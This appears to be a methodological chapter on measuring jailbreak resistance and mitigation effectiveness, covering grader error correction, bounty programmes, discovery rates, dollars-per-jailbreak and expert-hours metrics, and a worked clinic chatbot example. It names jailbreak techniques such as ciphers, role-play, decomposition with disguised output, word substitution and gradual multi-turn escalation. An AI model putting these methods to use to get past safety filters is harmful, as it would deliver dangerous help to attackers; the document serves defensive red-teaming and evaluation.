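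Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break a request into pieces and disguise the reply, and measured how much each lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%. The first attack cut its score to 32.3% and the second to 49%. Each question has four options, so the score under the first attack was only slightly better than the 25% or so expected from guessing.

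Such losses in accuracy compound when an attacker needs several correct answers. If a plan depended on ten independent questions of this difficulty, the model would get them all right about 5% of the time without an attack and less than 0.1% of the time under the milder attack. Cunningham and colleagues still regarded the attacks as a concern, because the two reduced accuracy by such different amounts that someone could probably find a third that reduced it less.

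Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered models' scores on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. The researchers tried ten ways of presenting the questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so a less careful attacker would see a larger drop. Scores also fell more on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall.

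Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The loss also affects how to interpret rubric scores. A high score from a weak model under a complicated attack may exaggerate the danger, because many details in the answer could be wrong. A high score from a strong model is more likely to be accurate.

### Checking and correcting the grader

Automated graders are themselves language models, and people have to measure how often the graders are wrong. Timm and colleagues compared FAR.AI's grader with human labels on 600 answers, and the two agreed on 89.0%. The grader flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes (its false-positive rate) and missed 23.6% of the successful attacks (its false-negative rate).

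A second person independently labelled a fifth of the answers, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 between people. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. If chance alone would produce 50%, a kappa of 0.80 means that the two people agreed on 90% of answers. In that case people disagreed with one another almost as often as the grader disagreed with them, and a better grader could hardly have proved itself against these labels.

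Known error rates allow a correction. Write $FP$ for the false-positive rate and $FN$ for the false-negative rate. The observed rate consists of the real successes that the grader catches and the failures that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times (1 - FN) + (1 - \text{true}) \times FP.$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - FP}{1 - FP - FN}.$$

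With FAR.AI's error rates, the denominator is $1 - 0.023 - 0.236 = 0.741$. An observed rate of 3% becomes $(0.03 - 0.023)/0.741$, or about 0.9%, and an observed 30% becomes about 37%. The correction lowers observed rates below about 9%, because most answers are then failures and even a few false alarms among them inflate the rate. It raises rates above that point because missed successes outnumber false alarms.

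If the clinic had used a grader with these error rates instead of its nurses, its 30% would have become 37%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that also allows for uncertainty in the error rates. For the clinic, this interval is about 29% to 47%, wider than the original 24% to 37%.

Low rates are harder to correct. The 95% interval for FAR.AI's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. At the lower end, an observed rate of 3% is corrected to 2.5%, and at the upper end the formula gives a negative number, which in practice means zero. The corrected figure of 0.9% therefore looks more precise than it is. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable with a weak grader, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

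All of this assumes that the grader's error rates carry over from the labelled answers to the new ones. According to Lee and colleagues, the share of successful attacks may change, but the grader must be equally likely to catch a success, and equally likely to wrongly flag a failure as a success, in both sets.

FAR.AI's own figures cast doubt on this. The grader missed 11.4% of successful attacks in cybersecurity and 33.3% in biology, so a single correction doesn't suit both fields. The 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful attacks, so the overall false-negative rate comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody knows how often the grader would miss a successful attack on one of the more resistant models.

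The way Timm and colleagues chose the answers is a bigger problem. They picked the 400 answers from Grok and Gemini so that the grader had flagged about half of them. Of the flagged answers, 97% were real successes, but so were 28% of the unflagged ones. If the grader flagged only 10% of answers in a full run and these two shares stayed the same, about 35% of all answers would be real successes, and the grader would miss 72% of them. Correcting for the published error rates would give an estimated success rate of only about 10%. A team that wants to reuse its error rates should label a random sample of answers, or weight a balanced sample back to the proportions of the full run.

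The final figures probably also overstate the grader's accuracy a little. At first the grader and the labels agreed on 86.0% of answers. Reviewers then reread the 84 disputed answers without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels to match the grader. They didn't reread the answers where the grader and label already agreed, though both may sometimes have been wrong.

No formula can help when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A 0% rate from such a grader may mean that there were no failures or that it missed them all, and only human labels can show which. FAR.AI has some human labels for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. People read 100 randomly chosen answers from each model and found no successful attacks, so the low rates for these two models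 don't depend on the grader alone.

People's time may be better spent grading answers than checking an automated grader. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven graders that judged which of two chatbot replies users preferred. For the same number of human labels, people's verdicts alone gave the more precise estimate in every case, although on an easier task the estimate was more precise with a grader. FAR.AI could hardly avoid using an automated grader, because it ran 1,500 attacks on several models. The clinic has 200 answers, which its nurses can read in a few days, and they can apply the same rule again after the engineers change the chatbot.

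## Measuring resistance by the effort an attack takes

When almost every attack fails, testers can't use the attack success rate to tell a good defence from a better one. Suppose one filter lets through one attack in 50,000 and another lets through one in 200,000. A team that tries 200 attacks on each will almost certainly record 0% for both, although the second is four times as hard to beat. Real attackers may try well over 200 times, and they need to find a universal jailbreak only once. For strong defences, testers therefore measure the effort a successful attack takes, in queries, hours or dollars.

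### Anthropic's bounty trial

Anthropic ran the bounty programme for its prototype filters through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes for software makers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 800 people applied and the company invited 405, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Anthropic estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the filters at least three times. For about two months they looked for a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

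The top bounty was $15,000, and payment for a report depended on how many of its answers passed rubric grading. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. They also knew how the filters were arranged. Criminals would usually lack both this knowledge and the feedback, since a beginner can't judge whether an answer about weapons is any good.

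None of the testers' 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. The only apparent one relied on the software fault that let text through after the filter had flagged it. Even when Anthropic combined each tester's best answers from all their reports, the most successful tester got only six questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

The questions varied a lot in difficulty, with more than 30 reports getting a passing answer to the easiest and only four to the hardest. If all ten had been as easy as the easiest one, somebody might well have found a universal jailbreak in the same time, so any measure of effort depends on the questions chosen. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

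Anthropic estimated the testers' hours from usage logs and a survey. It divided the logs into blocks of fixed length and counted the blocks in which each person had used the system. To calibrate these counts, it paid active testers $50 per survey response to report their hours, and told them that the payment didn't depend on the number they gave. These payments came to almost $3,000, so the calibration used at most 60 responses. The estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's headline claim of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore cautious, although people may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

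The 183 testers spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. This was a different test from one person working for 4,720 hours, because many of the testers probably spent their first day on the same well-known tricks. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of testing, which may have been too little to keep the most skilled attackers. Because the prototype refused so much ordinary traffic, the trial is good evidence only that a very strict filter can withstand a crowd of motivated testers, not that a filter fit for daily use would.

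Anthropic also used the results to estimate how much the filters would hinder a project with many steps. It assumed, from its most successful tester's record, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps would then be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Anthropic offers this figure only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A jailbreak that works on one step is probably more likely to work on the next, so the real chance could be considerably higher.

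### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to feed in parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for some of the other questions. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

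The effort behind that universal jailbreak depends on whose hours one counts. Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats from the 339 people who had passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Leaving out casual visitors makes sense for measuring resistance to people with some skill, but it also makes the filters look easier to break, since it drops almost two-thirds of the hours and none of the successes.

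Conditions favoured attackers in other ways. They could see at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so attackers could keep using any weakness they found. In a live service, it could have retrained the filters and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

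The grader made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Because only four people finished, even one wrong verdict could have mattered, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but failed the eighth.

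The trial of the prototype produced no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, and the demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours. These numbers are too small to show that the demonstration's filters were weaker than the prototype's, because two equally strong systems could easily produce the same results.

### Four filter systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues used a measure that adjusts for the amount of testing. They count a serious vulnerability when an attack gets more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The discovery rate is the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries:

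$$\text{discovery rate} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{\text{serious vulnerabilities}}{\text{queries}}.$$

The comparison covers the older design, which has separate input and output filters, and three newer designs that read the prompt and the answer together. The 95% intervals below come from a standard calculation for rare, independent events, not from the paper.

| Filter system | Model guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Discovery rate | 95% interval |
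|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

Testers needed about 53,000 queries per serious vulnerability against the separate filters and 198,000 against the production system. Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest discovery rate, but the intervals overlap heavily, and its interval contains the rates of the other three.

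A simple test shows how much chance could explain. Between them, the separate filters and the production system had 14 serious vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries. If the two were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 198/893 chance, or 22.2%, of turning up in the production system. The chance that at most one of the 14 did so is

$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15.$$

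A lead at least this large would therefore appear about one time in seven without any real improvement. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 0.05. If the one successful tester had given up a day early, the probability would have been 0.04, and the same filters would have seemed significantly better. More testing would have made the result less fragile. If testers had sent 695,000 queries to the production system and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four, and the one-sided p-value would have been between 0.01 and 0.03.

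The evidence is somewhat better for the newer designs as a group. Together they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test comparing them with the separate filters gives a p-value of about 0.045. That is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but only when the systems are grouped, and the grouping was chosen after the results were known. The test also assumes that the finds are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one tester reported several versions of the same idea.

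The testing conditions also changed. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions and rubrics as examples. It raised the top bounty to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Better examples and larger prizes should have helped the attackers. But testers no longer had to use up credits, which may have led them to send more careless queries and so lowered the discovery rate. Lower pay for partial successes may also have discouraged some reports.

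No two of the four systems differ only in their filters. The separate filters and the exchange classifier guarded different models, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system had different bounty rules, and the production system guarded a newer model than the two-stage system did. Cunningham and colleagues think the change in models matters little, because earlier results suggested that the filters account for most of a system's resistance.

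Discovery times were mixed. Red teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the separate filters, taking an average of 27 hours per jailbreak. They found only one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Serious vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one found in the production system took 30 hours.

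Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery of a serious vulnerability took 30 hours on the production system, longer than on any other system. This is weak evidence that its filters are better, because testers made only one such discovery there, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one even if the filters are equally good. Discovery times also come from testers' own reports and leave out everyone who failed. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, so the total effort per serious vulnerability was almost 60 times what the successful tester reported.

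No jailbreak from the bounty programme got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The discovery rate therefore describes only how the filters held up against the people the bounty attracted.

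### What zero finds can prove

A test with no successes doesn't prove that success is impossible, but it does limit how likely success can be. The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is again $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for the chance of success $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is at most about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

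In Anthropic's 2025 trial, none of 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 3/183, or one in 61 testers (1.6%). Counted in hours, the upper limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours of testing, or one per 1,080 if the true total was at the low end of Anthropic's estimate. A service with millions of users could have many people willing to put in that much time between them.

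Testers also found no jailbreak of the production system that worked on all eight questions. With 1,736 hours of testing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one such jailbreak per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. To show with the same confidence that such testers would need at least 10,000 hours on average to find one, Anthropic would have to run 30,000 hours of testing in which none was found.

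Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the production system, but this by itself gives little reason to think that the new filters are stronger. The separate filters had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. If the two systems were equally weak, there would still be about a 37% chance that all four turned up in the larger test and none in the smaller one.

The rule also depends on what counts as an attempt. Many queries are small variations on one idea and tend to fail together, so dividing three by the number of queries gives too optimistic a limit. Counting testers instead is safer, but they may also share ideas, for example from reading the same forums. No formula covers attackers unlike those in the test, as the experts who broke the two-stage system showed.

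### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in money. Timm and colleagues tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, then divided the cost of testing by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. In July 2026, they found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each, so testing the two models cost roughly $3,700 and $5,000 respectively. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

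According to the technical results, the $58 average for Grok covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one field. Most of those from random search worked in only one, and none was universal in biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak faces a different cost from the average over 63. Timm and colleagues modelled such an attacker, who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests to confirm they are reliable. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks. In the fields where FAR.AI found any universal jailbreaks, the expected cost of the first was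 $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

The choice of measure can change which field looks weakest. Grok was cheapest to break in cybersecurity by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak. But cybersecurity was the most expensive of the four fields by the cost of finding a first jailbreak, at $206, and chemistry was the cheapest.

The amounts also depend on how sensibly the attacker works. If the attacker skips the quick check on eight requests, the cost for Gemini rises to between $1,900 and $6,200, depending on the field. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost model, the companies' ranking stayed the same but the dollar amounts changed a great deal. They recommend using the figures to compare models, and don't regard them as what a real attacker would pay.

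Part of the reason is that the calculation assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so it leaves out the work of building one. An expert with the toolkit would do better than random search. Against Gemini, 231 of the veteran red-teamer's 500 attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with one in 56 of the random ones. The modelled cost also rises with the price the company charges per query, so a price increase alone could make a model "harder to break" by this measure.

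For models in which no universal jailbreak was found, FAR.AI uses the rule of three to set a lower limit of $14,200 on the expected cost of finding one. When none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, at most about one in 333 is likely to be, and the limit is the expected cost of testing 333 candidates. An attacker who is lucky or has a better way of choosing candidates could spend much less. The limit is the same for every model and field without a known universal jailbreak, including Grok in biology, so it reflects the size of the test and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

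Some of these zeros may reflect grading errors, because FAR.AI's grader missed a third of successful attacks in biology. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48 successes on average, below the 54 needed to count as universal. The misses can't be entirely random, because ten of the veteran's attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, some attacks on Grok 4.5 may have worked well enough in biology to worry its owner but scored below the threshold.

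FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them against every model would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues expect such attacks to be especially useful against the strongest defences. The $14,200 figure therefore applies to a fixed set of fairly simple attacks, and the two models that withstood them may be cheaper to break by other means.

### Hours of expert work

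The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares how long the institute's own experts needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no later edition by the end of October 2026.

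In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the institute's red team, Davies adds figures for different kinds of request and different companies.

| What differed | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Kind of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Company, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

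For anyone reading a company's safety claims, the most useful difference is the one between kinds of request. A company may have put most of its effort into biology, so a reader who learns that an attack there takes five hours can infer little about how the same model handles other dangerous subjects. This difference also explains how a model can look very secure in its official documentation while people post its harmful answers on social media within a day of its release.

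The 40-fold increase needs more cautious interpretation. The expert spent the 10 minutes on the older system finding and applying an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer system. Blocking the public attack alone would have lengthened the time considerably. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes. The institute credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of reported jailbreaks, which is plausible, but two systems are too few to establish a trend.

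More recently, cybersecurity safeguards have taken similar amounts of time to break. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

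Much of the gap between the institute's seven hours and the thousands of hours in Anthropic's tests comes from what each figure includes. The institute counts the time its experts took to succeed, while Anthropic's totals include the time spent by everyone who failed. Anthropic's closest equivalents are the 27 and 100 hours that successful testers reported. The institute's experts also bring tools and knowledge from earlier jailbreaks, and the seven hours don't include the years it took to acquire them.

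Access can shorten the work further. For the institute's tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI provided internal documents, unreleased prototypes and model versions with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. The institute expects that beginners would need far longer. It doesn't claim that its times measure real-world danger, because they don't show whether a novice could use the answers.

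Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and notes that the institute has jailbroken every model it has tried. The hours an expert needs to break a filter can also fall because attack tools improve, even if the filter hasn't changed. In February 2026, for example, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company that compares two versions of its filters by hours therefore needs equally skilled testers with the same tools and access to attack both versions at about the same time.

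## Showing that an added mitigation works

The clinic's engineers have now trained an input filter on the red team's attack prompts and rewritten the chatbot's system prompt so that the model sends anyone who asks about changing a dose to a clinician. The team needs six checks to find out whether these changes work, because each check can miss a mistake that another catches.

| Check | False conclusion that it prevents |
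|---|---|
| Replay the attacks that worked before | The engineers made a change, so the fault must be gone |
| Run held-out attacks | The filter blocks its training examples, so it recognises dangerous requests |
| Have people who know about the change attack it afresh | Old attacks fail, so new ones will too |
| Test harmless traffic | Fewer attacks succeed, so the chatbot is better |
| Test the production endpoint | The test copy is safe, so patients are |
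| Repeat after each update | The repair worked in May, so it works now |

Replay comes first because it takes only an afternoon, and there is no point in paying people to attack a filter that fails it.

### Replaying the old attacks

The team sends the same 200 prompts to the repaired chatbot, and the nurses grade the answers by the same rule without knowing which version wrote them. Successful attacks fall from 60 to 12.

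The team replays all 200 prompts, including the 140 that failed, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another day. Suppose every prompt has a 30% chance of getting past the safety layers. Even if the engineers had changed nothing, only about 18 of the 60 prompts that succeeded would succeed again, and a team that replayed only those 60 would wrongly conclude that the mitigation had blocked 70% of them. If the team replayed all 200, about 42 of the 140 prompts that first failed would now succeed, bringing the total back to about 60 and showing that nothing had improved.

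Published comparisons can have a similar bias. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. As OpenAI expected, those earlier models refused fewer of the prompts than Astra did, because the prompts were designed to beat them. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts also came from attacks on older models, the gap exaggerates the improvement, though this bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

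### A paired test

The clinic has two results for every prompt, so it can compare them in pairs.

| | Succeeds after the repair | Fails after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Failed before | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 56 prompts whose result changed. The other 144 came out the same way both times, so they give no clue about whether the repair helped or hurt. If it made no difference, a changed prompt would be equally likely to have gone either way. With $b$ prompts fixed and $c$ newly broken (attacks that used to fail and now succeed), the test statistic is

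$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(52-4)^2}{52+4} \approx 41.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The exact version of the test treats the 56 changes as fair coin tosses, and a split at least as lopsided as 52 to 4 would occur about once in 90 billion tries. The success rate fell by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 31.

With a change this large, a test that ignored the pairs would lead to the same conclusion. Pairing matters more for small improvements. If the repair had fixed 12 prompts and broken two others, the number of successful attacks would have fallen only from 60 to 50. A test that treats these results as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts gives a p-value of about 0.26, so the drop could easily be chance, while the paired test gives about 0.01.

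The four newly broken prompts need to be checked separately. A filter that only blocks messages can't make an answer more dangerous, so these attacks succeeded either by chance or because of the new system prompt. The team can run each of them ten times on both versions to find out which.

McNemar's statistic, however large, gives no information about new attacks. Suppose the engineers had stored the 200 prompts and blocked any message identical to one of them. All 60 attacks that had succeeded would now fail, no others would start to succeed, and the statistic would be 60. An attacker could get past this filter by changing one character, yet it would score higher than the genuine repair.

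### Held-out attacks

A filter can unintentionally become almost useless by overfitting to known attacks. Training rewards it for separating harmful examples from harmless ones, and it may do so by recognising the testers' favourite phrases instead of the danger in the request.

The clinic could detect overfitting by withholding one of its five disguises from the engineers. The invented results below have the same totals as before.

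| Prompts | Number | Succeeded before | Succeed after | Fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four disguises that the engineers saw | 160 | 48 | 2 | 47 | 1 |
| One disguise kept back | 40 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 12 | 52 | 4 |

The repair stopped almost all the attacks the engineers knew about but barely affected the others. On the 40 held-out prompts, eight results changed, and McNemar's statistic is 0.5. That is too few changes to rule out a modest improvement, but these results give the clinic no reason to expect protection from disguises it hasn't thought of.

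Holding out every prompt that uses one disguise is important. If the team had instead set aside 40 prompts at random, the engineers would have seen dozens of examples of every disguise, and the held-out prompts would have closely resembled the training examples.

Anthropic followed this principle when it tested its improved 2025 filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and text transformations that it hadn't used to vary the filters' training data. Some were new, and others were designed to beat a filtered system. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic reports that 4.4% succeeded with the filters added.

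That is good evidence that the filters had learned more than their training examples, but all 5,681 attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the disguises varied much more than the subject. Anthropic had also set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible from its jailbreak collection, within limits on false positives. That collection included the 5,681 attempts, so Anthropic may have used them to set the thresholds even if it kept them out of the training.

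Cunningham and colleagues later replayed about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the filters. One person's attempts tend to be variations on a few ideas, so splitting the exchanges at random would have put some versions of an idea in the training data and others in the test.

A held-out set also becomes less useful each time it is used. Once the clinic's engineers learn that the fifth disguise still works, they will train the filter on it, and the next test will need a sixth. Even choosing a setting by its test result makes the set less independent. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two filters and chose the weights that stopped the most attacks in the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their best combination, so this choice probably inflated the result only slightly.

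### What each layer contributes

Replay can also help a team decide which layers are worth having. The table shows the results of Anthropic's replay of its bounty queries, along with the share of attacks that still succeeded after each new layer.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the previous row's successes |
|---|---|---|
| None (unguarded model) | About 16% | – |
| Refusal training | About 14% | 88% |
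| Refusal training and input filter | 2% | 14% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% | 25% |

The input filter seems to provide most of the protection, but this comparison depends on the order of the filters. The output filter came last, so it could only stop attacks that the input filter had missed. It stopped three-quarters of those, and might have stopped many more attacks if it had been the only filter.

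The baseline of 16% is low because testers had reworded the forbidden questions to get past both filters. Someone using an unguarded model would have no reason to disguise a question and could get a harmful answer by asking directly.

For the same reason, 14% is a poor estimate of how often people can break refusal training. Anthropic notes that some well-known universal jailbreaks still work on models without filters, but they were not among the bounty programme's successful attacks. The held-out test gives a figure of 86% for refusal training, largely because Anthropic had discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unguarded model, so almost every remaining prompt could get one. A company could make refusal training look strong or hopeless by choosing which figure to report, even though neither is wrong.

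Anthropic also replayed the bounty queries against improved filters for the same kinds of weapon. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, even though the new filters blocked far less ordinary traffic. Anthropic warns that this result may not be fully representative, because the testers had not attacked the improved filters directly. They had spent two months learning the prototype's weaknesses, and the new filters may have had different ones.

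### Attacking the repaired system afresh

The clinic therefore gives its testers two days with the repaired chatbot and tells them what has changed. A tester who knows that the new filter reads incoming messages one at a time might begin with harmless questions and bring up the dose only gradually.

Held-out attacks can't replace this check, because they were devised before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Similarly, Anthropic's filter design did very well on the 5,681 held-out attempts, but reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks later broke it.

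The clinic will learn more from fresh attacks if testers attack both the old version and the new one. It could use four testers, two starting with each version, since everyone will be quicker the second time. If they typically need ten minutes to get a dangerous dose from the old version and three hours from the new one, the repair has made attacks harder. If they need ten minutes for both, the repair offers little protection against a determined attacker, despite the drop from 60 successes to 12.

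Anthropic gave government testers a similar range of versions, from unprotected models to fully guarded ones. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. They also saw the filters' scores in real time, so they could tell whether a change had brought a blocked attack closer to getting through. Their automated tools later turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one through repeated small improvements. Replaying only the weak version would have made the filters look safer than they were.

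OpenAI's tests of Astra include automated attackers that read each answer and adjust over several turns. OpenAI didn't use these attackers in training and made them quite different from the ones it did use. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is much harder than doing well on average. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, so its improvement isn't limited to prompts written to beat those models.

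### The price in refusals and computing

The repair may also have made the clinic's chatbot less useful. To find out, the team draws 200 harmless questions at random from the logs and sends them to both versions. The old version refuses six and the new one refuses 20. Fifteen questions are newly refused and one is newly answered, which gives a McNemar statistic of 12.25, so this change is also unlikely to be due to chance.

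Whether the extra refusals are acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one message in a thousand is an attack, and real attacks succeed as often as the red team's did. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the mitigation reduces the number of dangerous answers from 30 to six. It also adds about 7,000 refusals among the 99,900 harmless messages. The clinic would therefore refuse roughly 290 harmless questions for every dangerous answer it prevented.

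The engineers would probably respond by loosening the filter's threshold. The team would then have to repeat the attacks as well, because a looser filter lets more of them through. Attack and refusal results can be considered together only if they come from the same version at the same threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 results cover different versions of its system. A prototype survived the bounty programme, while another version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. That version had smaller filters, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons, so the two results can't be combined to describe one system.

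| System | Refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% of traffic | More than the next version |
| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 points more than without filters | 23.7% |
| Production system, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

Anthropic measured the 2026 system's refusal rate on the same design that human red teamers tested. It ran the filters on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

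Anthropic's reported 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The first is an increase over a model without filters, and the second is the share of all traffic that the filters blocked, including any harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison by reporting production refusal rates for four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the older design.

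| Design | Production traffic refused | Computing cost of filters, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this comparison, the production system refuses about a third less than the older design and slightly more than the two designs in between. Its main advantage is that it uses little compute, because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter.

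A team should also check whether a simpler mitigation would work as well. Anthropic compared its improved 2025 filters, which were specially trained, with three versions of a filter made by only prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained filters stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and needed less computing than all three.

### Testing the production endpoint

So far the clinic has tested only a copy of its chatbot. Patients may still be using the old version, or the phone app may route messages around the new filter. The team therefore takes 30 attack prompts that the filter blocked on the test copy and sends them through the live website and app. If any get through, the engineers should look for a configuration fault, like those the UK's AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's products, before retraining the filter.

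Evaluators can also set up the test incorrectly. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

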